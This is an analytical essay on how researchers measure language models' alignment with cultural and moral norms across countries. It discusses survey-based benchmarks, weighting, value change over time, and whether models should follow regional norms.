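Training for one purpose can make a model worse at something else. Ramezani and Xu (2023) give an early example in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*. They tested models trained mainly on English text by measuring whether a model was more likely to complete a phrase such as "In Egypt, getting a divorce is" with "always justifiable" or "never justifiable", and repeated this with other pairs of judgments.

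Before further training, GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with English speakers' ratings of 100 actions. When the researchers named countries and compared the scores with World Values Survey averages on 19 topics, the correlation was at most 0.41. Training on survey data improved estimates across countries but made those for English speakers' norms less accurate.

The two sets of questions differ in subject as well as geography. The English ratings include many acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as killing people, while the surveys concentrate on disputed subjects such as divorce. A model that learns to expect disagreement between countries may become less certain where people mostly agree. The loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that better estimates for Egypt require worse ones for Britain.

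Oh and colleagues produced a similar loss when they trained only on choices that contradicted the general reward model, without reducing the weight of extreme ones. The resulting models learned what set a country apart but became worse at predicting the preferences its people share with others. They predicted 63.0% of a country's distinctive choices but only 46.9% of all its choices, which is worse than chance.

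Other recent results look better, but they measure different things. PLURAL's Brazilian model scored 63.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 63.2% before training. The model therefore didn't lose much general knowledge, but it may still have become less accurate about other countries' morals, which MMLU doesn't test. On the GLOBE dimension for kindness and generosity, PLURAL's models moved further from the countries' scores on average. Dey and colleagues' American model matched Americans' moral answers much better after training, but it was trained on American choices, so the result doesn't show what training for another country would do.

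A Brazilian model that misjudges British norms does little harm if British users have their own model. A steerable model serves users in every country, so training it on one country's data could worsen its responses for another. Its developer would need to test it for every country before and after training, including countries whose data didn't change.

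## Why one benchmark does not represent global values

A developer who has tested a model in every country a survey covers may want to claim that the model reflects the world's values. Regulators may soon have scores that encourage such claims. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* proposes a permanent test called SAIA, which would put World Values Survey questions to widely used models and compare their answers with those of people in different countries.

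A benchmark could establish how well a model matches the countries it covers on the questions it includes. The claim that it represents global values assumes that national averages describe the people in each nation, that the questions are representative of others that could have been included, and that they mean the same thing everywhere. It also assumes that there is a right way to combine results from different countries and that the answers are still current.

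As with everyday norms, a high correlation between a model's answers and a country's may mostly reflect what countries have in common. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) reports that, for most pairs of countries, the shares of people who favour various positions in the World Values Survey have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95.

### Countries are not cultures

If a country has two groups of equal size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other approve of something, the national approval rate is 50%. A model that approves half the time matches that rate but misses each group by 30 points. A model that approves 80% of the time matches the first group and misses the second by 60 points. Both models miss the groups by an average of 30 points, but a national benchmark gives the first model a perfect score and the second a 30-point error.

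Within the United States, models resemble some people more than others. Santurkar and colleagues compared models with respondents to a Pew panel and found that the models mirrored liberal, educated and wealthy people, according to a summary in *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024).

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that collects public opinion on AI, argues in *Democracy and AI* that polarisation prevents experts from writing a test of political bias that all sides in the US would accept. It consulted about 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives, who produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging answers. It reports more than 70% agreement across political groups on what counts as bias. This suggests that a single national test can work when people agree on how to judge an answer, for example by whether it is truthful, but the finding doesn't help with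 a benchmark that needs one American answer on abortion.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, measured how much country and personal background matter in Europe. They used European Social Survey answers from 50,116 people interviewed in 2023 and 2024 in 29 European countries and Israel. They then asked ten models 47 of the survey's questions on values and opinions, in English and without naming a country. They put each question to each model 20 times and used its most common answer. Two of the ten were the same Mistral model with different reasoning settings.

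Each person got an alignment score with each model, which was the average over the questions of

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

If a person picks 2 on a five-option question and the model picks 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. On the questions that all ten models answered, country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in these scores between people for Mistral Large and 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The other models fell between 15% and 22%. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, explained no more than country did. Country and characteristics together explained at most 42.8%, so most of the variation was between people from the same country with similar backgrounds, or was due to chance.

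The scores measure how well people match the models, not how much people's values differ. The average score was 0.090 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria, the widest gap between countries. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and people who were comfortable on their income scored 0.039 higher than those in the greatest difficulty. The gap between women and men was under 0.01.

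Demographic differences, such as the share of graduates or religious people, explain little of the variation between countries. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to resemble the whole sample on the 15 characteristics, the standard deviation of the country averages for Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. A researcher therefore can't replace countries with demographic groups, or the reverse.

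### Topics are not interchangeable

How much country mattered depended on the questions. Twenty-one of them come from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read a description of a person and say how similar they are to that person. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country explained much less on these questions than on the wider set, and less than personal characteristics did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set, which includes questions on subjects such as climate change and the European Union, may partly measure a country's politics and media.

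The choice of questions also slightly affected the ranking of models. When the researchers dropped the questions that some models had refused, the top six stayed in order and the bottom four changed places, with GPT-5.2 rising from ninth to seventh. Those four scored within about 0.01 of one another, and the smaller set of questions was part of the larger one, so this was a mild test of how much the choice of questions matters.

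The top two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, also tended to choose the middle of the scale. If people's answers are spread evenly over five options, a model that always picks the middle option scores 0.76, while one that always picks an end scores 0.60. Part of the top two models' lead may therefore come from choosing middle answers rather than from agreeing with people.

Benchmarks whose questions are less closely related can lead to opposite conclusions about whether models understate the differences between societies. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) asked four recent models how people in 40 countries would answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. It checked each model on the map's two axes and found clear evidence that countries were placed too close together in only three of the eight cases. Yet Eriksson and colleagues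 found that models reproduced less than half of the true spread between societies on everyday norms.

The two teams tested different model versions, but three of the model families were the same. Familiarity with the questions is one possible explanation for the difference. Researchers have published World Values Survey results for decades, and Wightman and colleagues worry that models have memorised them, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

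In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether a few topics can stand in for many. They had five models, all now old, answer Hofstede's questionnaire as if they were people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries using all six of his cultural dimensions, then repeated the grouping with every smaller subset. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem lies partly in culture itself.

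With more dimensions, agreement rose above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical groups. However, a selection of five dimensions includes all but one of the six in the full set, so high agreement is unsurprising. Each model also answered for only 13 countries, so differences between models could look like differences between countries. The experiment is good evidence against judging a model's cultural fit from one or two dimensions, but it doesn't establish how many would be enough.

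### Questions carry their authors' assumptions

Khan and colleagues also showed how an answer format can create a result. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries in pairs. It appeared to rank them on a four-point scale, which had no neutral option and so required a preference even if the model had none, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale.

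A translated survey can keep assumptions that don't fit the new country. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question people find clear and relevant in one country may confuse them in another. Statisticians therefore test for measurement invariance, meaning that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way everywhere. Wightman and colleagues cite 2016 research that found the World Values Survey's value scales lacked this invariance outside rich, post-industrial democracies. The portrait questions have done better in tests across Europe.

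Pistilli and colleagues built CIVICS from existing statements in German, Italian, French, English and Turkish. Native or near-native speakers on the team chose 699 statements from governments, civil rights groups, news agencies and similar sources in nine national contexts. The statements concern immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy. The team then tested whether models agreed with each statement, disagreed or refused to answer.

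Models refused more often when the statements were in English or translated into it, so a researcher who used only English translations would have overestimated how often they refuse. Responses also varied by subject, with most models endorsing statements on LGBTQI rights and rejecting those on immigration, especially the Italian statements.

However, local sources make countries harder to compare. All the English-language Canadian statements are about LGBTQI rights or surrogacy, and all the Australian ones are about disability or social welfare. If a model's overall scores for Canada and Australia differ, the difference in topics could be the entire reason. With a translated survey, respondents in every country at least answer roughly the same questions.

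CIVICS also reflects its authors' assumptions. They looked for statements about rights, and the five who labelled them were all White and lived in the US, the UK or the EU. Like NormAd, the dataset has no answers from a population to compare with a model's. The conclusion of *CIVICS* accordingly describes any single dataset, including this one, as part of a larger framework.

The Collective Intelligence Project, Microsoft Research and Karya, which has workers across India, built a benchmark called Samiksha. Karya's workers helped write and judge more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages on health, farming, education and law. The benchmark is well suited to decisions about Indian services, but it would be a poor guide to how well a model serves Brazilian farmers.

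### A global average needs weights

Even with perfect questions, someone must decide how much each country counts. The overall score of a model m is

overall score = Σ w(c) × S(m, c)

where S(m, c) is the model's similarity to country c, and the weights w(c) add up to 1. In this invented example, country A has 90 million people and country B has 10 million.

| | Country A | Country B | Equal weight per country | Weight by population |
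|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Model 1 ranks higher when every country has equal weight, but model 2 ranks higher when countries are weighted by population. The order reverses when country A's weight passes two-thirds. Changing the weights can reverse a ranking unless one model does at least as well as the other in every country.

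Each choice has a drawback. With equal weights, a person in B counts nine times as much as a person in A. With population weights, India and China make up about a third of the world score, and a model can perform poorly in dozens of small countries with almost no effect on its score. A company might instead weight countries by how many users it has in each, but then people who can't afford the service, or don't find it useful, have no influence on whether it improves for them.

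Wightman and colleagues chose not to weight by population because they didn't want the largest countries to dominate the results. Their overall scores average over respondents, a third scheme not shown in the table, so each country counts roughly in proportion to the number of people interviewed there.

Countries without data get zero weight under any weighting scheme. *Demanding Results* (2025), the Rockefeller Foundation's survey report on international cooperation, uses "global" to mean the combined results of 34 countries. The report states this, but a headline that quotes a global percentage may leave it out.

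### Values change over time

A benchmark with fixed human answers can penalise a model for being up to date. If approval of divorce in a country has risen from 40% to 50% since the survey, a model that still gives 40% gets a perfect score, while one that gives the current 50% is scored as 10 points off.

Daryani and colleagues used World Values Survey data from about 1999 to 2023 to see how far models follow changes in countries' values. Most of the 40 countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, but six, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, clearly reversed direction. The researchers asked models about each country without specifying a year, then asked again with the year of each survey.

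| Model | Distance from latest survey position | Years behind latest survey | Share of real movement reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 68% |

The first two columns of figures come from prompts without a year. The last column gives the median for ten countries that moved steadily in one direction. Qwen was the least accurate about where countries are now but reproduced the most movement. It didn't get the timing right, though. Its steps matched the real ones no better in the right order than in a shuffled one. Gemini was the only model whose steps matched better in the right order in every version of the test.

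The lag in years is probably an overestimate. The researchers matched each model's answer to the closest survey, then counted the years from that survey to the latest one. An answer can't be matched to a survey after the latest, so any error in placing a country can only increase the lag. The evidence on reversals is clearer. Six countries and four models gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal, and the models reproduced both a sharp turn and at least half the real distance in only four.

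More frequent surveys could keep a baseline current. The Collective Intelligence Project runs one, Global Dialogues, every two months. Each round includes a core set of questions, along with others on particular topics and from partner organisations, according to the project's *Global Dialogues* page. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), written for Prolific, which recruits the participants, reports that each round has 1,000 people from more than 70 countries. The sample represents each world region in proportion to its population.

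Southeast Asia, for example, has 8.5% of the population and so gets 85 places. In regions where Prolific has many participants, the sample is also balanced by country and sex. Elsewhere, places are first come, first served for people from any country in the region, so one country could fill most of them. Participants use one of seven languages and, like the Moral Machine's users, chose to take part.

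Even if the sample were random, an even split among 85 people would have a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. For the full sample of 1,000, a change between two rounds would have to exceed about 4.5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The project planned to add panels in 2026, questioning the same people repeatedly, which would make real change easier to detect.

The project's published figures also need careful reading because they differ between reports. *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds and more than 6,000 people for 2025, while *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds and more than 10,000 people. In the first, 37% think AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives, while in the second, 58% agree with a similar statement about local elected representatives. A difference in wording or round, or a mistake, could explain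 the gap.

Global Dialogues mostly covers how people use AI and what they think of it, so it can't update a baseline of views on divorce or religion. Its answers can still test models on the subjects it covers. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, describes using them to check how well models predict what particular groups of people would say.

### What a responsible report states

Polling organisations already publish much of the information readers need. Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* lists the sample size, dates, languages, interview method, exclusions and margin of error for each country in its World Poll. A report on a model should also describe how the researchers questioned the model and combined the results. The European study provides an example.

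| What to state | In the European study |
|---|---|
| Population | People aged 15 and over in private households in 29 European countries and Israel |
| Date | Interviews in 2023 and 2024; exact model versions |
| Topics | Trust, politics, climate change, gay and lesbian rights, and personal values; main results use only questions that all ten models answered |
| Language | English for the models; various languages for respondents |
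| Weights | Adjusted for who responded within each country, but not for countries' populations |
| Uncertainty | Sampling error below 0.005 for overall scores; considerably more variation when the models' changing answers are included |

The uncertainty should also account for the prompt's wording and format, which Wightman and colleagues did not vary. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the answer options, or asking for a number instead of text, often shifted older models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. If the gap between two models is smaller than the shift such a change causes, the report should call them tied.

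## When a model should follow regional norms

A high score for matching regional opinion doesn't settle whether a model should express that opinion. One question in the World Values Survey asks whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that 91% of New Zealanders answered "never". In Tajikistan only 23% did, and most people chose a point between "never" and "always". A model that reproduced the Tajik answers would get an excellent score, but it would tell about three in four users that a beating can be justified.

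### Reasons to follow local norms

The case for local norms is easiest to make for manners, because advice is worse when it ignores how other people will react. A guest in Egypt who clears his plate on a model's advice may offend his host, and he gains nothing by it.

Local norms can also reflect circumstances that an outsider doesn't know about. Where care homes are bad and neighbours help look after old people, keeping an elderly father at home may be better for him as well as expected. A model that treats a care home as the normal solution would give advice suited to a different place.

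Respect is a separate reason to follow regional norms. A woman who believes she owes her father a place in her house isn't necessarily wrong, and she may have thought about it longer than anyone who trained the model.

Of the reasons for a model to follow regional norms, the export of values most concerns critics of AI companies. A foreign friend who thinks a grown woman should put her career first is one voice among many, but a model that leans the same way nudges millions of people in dozens of countries in the same direction, and none of them agreed to it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) suspect that attempts to align AI with a single set of values may end with one group imposing its values on the others (*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*).

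### Reasons not to

Majorities can be unjust, especially when what they approve harms other people. A survey on wife-beating counts a husband's answer and a wife's answer equally, although only the wife risks being beaten.

A model that follows the majority also overrides dissenters. A Tajik woman who asks a chatbot about her husband's violence may well belong to the 23% who dissent, and she may be asking a chatbot because the people around her hold the majority view. If the model adopts that view, it will give her the same answer they would.

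A model that follows regional norms also risks stereotyping its users. People within a country disagree so much that a user's nationality is weak evidence of what that user thinks. A model stereotypes an Indian user, for example, if it assumes from his nationality that he wants to obey his parents.

These objections are weak against a norm of leaving food on a plate but strong against one that condones violence. The difference seems to depend on how much of a burden the norm imposes, who bears it, and whether that person can refuse. None of the objections justifies misreporting local opinion to a user who asks about it.

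### Whether approval can make something right

"Most people here approve of it" doesn't entail "it is right" without a premise connecting approval with rightness. Moral relativists supply one. On a simple version of their view, "right" means "permitted by the norms of the society in question", so New Zealanders and Tajiks can both be correct about their own societies, and no neutral standard ranks one society's norms above the other's.

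If majority opinion in a society determines what is right there, a woman who campaigns against wife-beating where most people accept it is wrong by definition until she persuades the majority. The relativist can answer that a society also has deeper norms, such as looking after one's family, and that the reformer appeals to those. This is a good answer, but it means that a poll of current opinion is an unreliable guide even to what is right locally.

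Relativism also doesn't guarantee respect for other cultures. If a developer's society approves of spreading its values abroad, a relativist has to say the developer does nothing wrong by doing so. The view that nobody may impose values on others is a universal moral claim.

A universalist holds that some acts are wrong everywhere, whatever the majority thinks. She can still give local norms a large role, because one principle can require different conduct in different places. In Egypt, not insulting a host means leaving some food, while in Ukraine, according to one etiquette entry that researchers use, it means finishing the meal. It is hard for her to say which principles are universal, because people have often mistaken their own customs for moral law. That is a reason to count only a few principles as universal, but hardly a reason to think there are none.

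In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own name, try to avoid the choice. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on a single ethics. They point to disagreements that persist despite more education and time to think, and propose that designers treat such disagreement as permanent and focus on managing conflict.

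Persistent disagreement doesn't show that nobody is right, since one side may just be wrong. But Leibo and colleagues need only the weaker claim that a system in use today can't wait for everyone to agree. They also deny that "anything goes". They see the condemnation of war crimes, for example, as a principle that people built and now defend because living together depends on it.

The weak point is what counts as living together. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that coercion and habit can keep a society stable as well as consent can. For example, a village where wives put up with beatings may be stable. Objecting to it requires a principle about how people may treat each other, and universalists will feel that this proves them right.

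### Checking survey answers against human rights documents

Human rights documents are an obvious source of such principles. Zhou and colleagues had five models answer the World Values Survey: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. Three models then checked each answer against the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them flagged it as breaking an article. The researchers repeated this with declarations from South-East Asia, the Arab states and Africa, which partly addresses the objection that human rights are a Western standard.

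For instance, the judges flagged GPT-3.5 and BLOOM for agreeing that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. The table shows the share of each model's answers that the judges flagged.

| Model | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab Charter | African Charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
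| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

The paper's abstract reports that BLOOM and Qwen, the models least aligned with WEIRD values, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which the researchers consider the most WEIRD of the five models, did about as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and worse than BLOOM, the least WEIRD, under all three regional documents. The results from five models, all now old and of very different ability, don't establish that less Western models are more likely to violate rights.

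Some of the flags are also doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges treated this as a violation of political rights, although an answer can report an abuse without approving of it. The researchers checked 150 answers by hand and found the judges 91% accurate. If about 14% of those answers were real violations, a judge that never flagged anything would have been 86% accurate.

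The researchers who did the checking also disagreed about some answers, such as not wanting drug addicts as neighbours, which could be discrimination or a personal preference. Human rights documents are most useful for ruling out extremes, and they don't cover questions such as whether a daughter should take in her father.

### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect reasonable disagreement on questions like that one. Suppose a user asks whether it is acceptable to move her father into a care home, and opinion in her country divides as in the earlier example, with 50% saying it is acceptable, 30% saying it depends and 20% saying it is unacceptable.

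- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of reasonable views. The model explains why many people see a care home as a responsible choice, why others see it as a failure of duty, and what the answer might depend on. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a public will take seriously.
- **Steerable pluralism** means adopting a view on request. If the user asks what someone with a strong sense of filial duty would say, the model argues that she should take him in.
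- **Distributional pluralism** means reproducing how opinion divides in a population. Over many separate conversations, the model gives the three answers in those proportions.

A social Turing test that compares answer distributions measures distributional pluralism. When researchers add a cultural prompt, they steer the model towards a country before measuring the model's answer distribution.

A model can therefore fail the test by doing one of the other things well. Few people answer a question about their father by setting out the arguments on each side. If a model always did so, and researchers recorded this as "it depends", the best possible judge of a single answer would be right 85% of the time.

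Matching the distribution is useful to a researcher who wants to test a questionnaire before paying for interviews. It serves the daughter badly, because one in five women asking her question would be told, by chance, that a care home is unacceptable. She would be better served by the range of views, or by a particular perspective if she asked for it.

If a model presents a range of views, someone must decide which ones are reasonable enough to include. The share of people who hold a view can't be the test, because a model in Tajikistan would then have to offer arguments for beating one's wife. The same question arises when a user steers a model toward a view that would hurt someone else.

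### When a custom conflicts with what someone wants

A model that follows a country's norms will sometimes have to put them ahead of a person's preferences. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, June 2026) presents PACT, a test of such conflicts. In one scenario, a guest in India wants to start eating while the food is hot, although guests there usually wait for the host. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference.

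The researchers took customs from NormAd and from CultureAtlas, a collection based on Wikipedia, and had GPT-4o invent a plausible preference that clashed with each. They varied the age and gender of both people, and whether the person acting came from the same country, a nearby one or a distant one. PACT has 48 variations of each of its 6,640 scenarios, for a total of 318,720 items.

In one of the main comparisons, the share of cases in which models allowed the preference ranged from 0.8% for a small Mistral model to 34.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. These percentages depend heavily on the set-up, so no single figure describes how strict a model is. In another set of runs, Llama allowed the preference 74% to 78% of the time. A DeepSeek model allowed it in 24% of the CultureAtlas cases but 2% of the NormAd cases.

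The researchers also varied whether the guest and the host wanted to keep the custom, and they included larger models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, in this part. When the guest wanted to skip the custom and the host wanted to keep it, these larger models allowed the guest's preference in 1.9% of cases on average. When both wanted to skip it, the models allowed this in 26.2% of cases. They therefore upheld the custom about three-quarters of the time even when neither person wanted it, which doesn't seem to respect either of them.

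Country mattered more than age or gender. Llama was most willing to allow personal preferences in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and least willing in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. On average, models were also stricter with people from the country itself than with foreigners, so a Pakistani who wanted to depart from a Pakistani custom would get less support than an Australian visitor. Part of the difference between countries may come from the customs, since a rule about religious dress is more serious than a rule about tipping. Even so, critics of cultural stereotyping would predict this pattern.

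Borah and colleagues recruited 200 participants in five countries through Prolific. Each read seven scenarios from a pool of 63 and said what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the personal preference.

| Participants' country | What I would do | What most people would consider appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42% | 30% |
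| South Africa | 34% | 41% |
| India | 24% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 24% | 22% |
| United States | 23% | 27% |

Most answers in every country favoured the custom. Brazilians were noticeably more willing to ignore it themselves than to call ignoring it appropriate, so a model trained on perceived norms would be stricter than Brazilians are. With an average of 40 people per country, the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. Americans and South Africans leaned the opposite way from Brazilians, which doesn't fit the idea that people in individualistic countries put their own wishes first. Borah and colleagues suggest that people sometimes choose the polite action even when they don't think anyone requires it.

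Participants agreed with one another least about scenarios set in their own country. Outsiders see a custom as a rule because they don't know when the people who live with it let it go. A model that has learned about a country mainly from outsiders' descriptions may therefore treat its customs as stricter than they are.

The models often chose the same option as the human majority, but their answers were a poor guide to which scenarios divided people. The researchers had each model answer as people of various countries, ages and genders, then checked whether its answers varied more where people's did. The highest correlation was only 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. Giving models these details brought OLMo's and Qwen's answers closer to people's but moved DeepSeek's further away.

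PACT allows only two answers, but good advice often matches neither. For example, the hungry guest could mention to the host how good the food smells. A language model also generated the preferences, so the test can't show how often real users face such conflicts or how much they care about them.

### Reading norms instead of storing them

Gillian Hadfield, an economist who studies legal and social rules, thinks it is a mistake to treat norms as a list that a model can learn in advance, as datasets like these do. In her talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) criticises both the usual ways of giving a model values: collecting people's preferences and writing principles for the model to follow. In her view, a society's norms emerge and change as people judge one another's behaviour, in courts and legislatures but also in arguments about who left the milk out at work. A written constitution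 means little without institutions that settle what phrases such as "due process" require in a particular case.

Hadfield wants AI systems to have what she calls normative competence. A person dropped into an unfamiliar community can work out what is acceptable there, mainly by watching what others punish and whose judgments they treat as final. She gives the example of an image generator that had instructions not to draw only white men, and so produced absurd pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A human illustrator would have known better, or asked whether the client was a historian or was staging a musical.

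At the time of the talk, her group was still testing whether software agents that give special attention to punishment learn a new community's rules faster, including arbitrary ones. Chatbots also face a practical obstacle, since they usually have only one user's account of a situation and can't watch how the neighbours react.

Leibo and colleagues' 2024 theory of appropriateness starts from a similar idea. They define a norm as behaviour that a group encourages, or whose opposite it discourages, through customary signs of approval and disapproval. What is appropriate depends on the setting as much as the country. An AI assistant for comedy writing should behave differently from one for customer service, even if both are used in Cairo. In their 2025 paper, they derive four design principles from this theory, which are grounding behaviour in its context, letting communities customise their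 systems, continuing to adapt, and spreading control among many bodies instead of one.

Both proposals would handle change and local variety better than a fixed survey can, but neither solves the problem of unjust majorities. If a village punishes wives who complain, a system that learns norms from punishment will learn that norm. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared standards of appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. People who have to live in a community benefit from knowing what it will punish, but whether a model should help with the punishment is a separate decision.

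Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that a model's ability to cope with unfamiliar cultures matters more than its store of facts about familiar ones. They imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, learns how several pairs of friends write to each other, and starts impersonating them. Then a shipwreck brings a new pair with different habits, and nothing the octopus has memorised helps it imitate them. It would do better to notice that the messages are unfamiliar, keep the conversation going and learn quickly. They argue that a model will always meet people its training didn't cover, because cultures are so numerous and change so much.

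They propose that a model should know that practices vary, and that a system built on it should be able to explain what it has assumed and ask the user about the rest. To illustrate a test of the first ability, they put 25 questions to Llama 3.1 8B, such as which side of the road people drive on, with and without naming a country. A model with this ability should have low confidence in any one answer until the country is named, then much higher confidence. Llama's confidence rose on only 24% of the questions when the country was Iran, and on 48% when it was India or the United States.

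The driving example works because every country has one rule. On care homes, a model that became certain as soon as a user mentioned India would be making the mistake the researchers want to prevent. Asking the user is the more promising half of the proposal. A model can find out with one question whether a woman wants to meet her relatives' expectations or resist them, which no survey could have determined.

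### Norms for people and norms for machines

Nearly all the norms in these datasets are about how people should treat each other. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates these from norms about how an AI should treat its user. A chatbot can't follow a Sudanese rule about arriving on time for a gathering, but it should know the rule in case a guest asks. A Canadian rule against bringing up someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited can apply to both people and chatbots.

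People may expect different things of a machine than of a person, even where the same rule applies to both. Studies cited by Cheng and colleagues found that people relax norms such as returning favours with chatbots, and that what they want from AI varies between cultures. In a country where young people don't contradict their elders, an old man might still want a chatbot to tell him plainly that he has misread his prescription, which a model that copied local manners would not do.

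Cheng and colleagues also used language models to judge how often three older chatbots broke norms between people and norms for an AI. Without a country in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the first kind in 4% of cases and the second in 5%, while Gemini 2 Flash broke them in 22% and 23%. No human experts checked the verdicts, so these figures only illustrate the method. The distinction between the two kinds of norms matters because how people in a region treat each other may be the wrong baseline for how a model should treat them. Researchers would have to ask people in each country what they want from a model.

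### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on how their models should handle contested questions, and neither company tells a model to adopt the majority opinion of the user's country. In the 2025 versions of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI asks models to describe the significant views fairly, with more attention to those with more support and better evidence. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to give balanced information on disputed questions and to be reticent about their own opinions. It also warns against flattening the world's diversity. Both documents are closer to Overton pluralism than to reproducing any population's answers, so a model that followed them could do badly on a social Turing test and still behave as its developer intended.

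Companies in one country wrote these documents. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a project called collective alignment, which asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with the *Model Spec*. OpenAI reported that they largely agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they didn't. A sample of that size can reveal objections the company had missed, but spread over many countries, it is too small to show what people in each one want. OpenAI also still decided which objections to act on.
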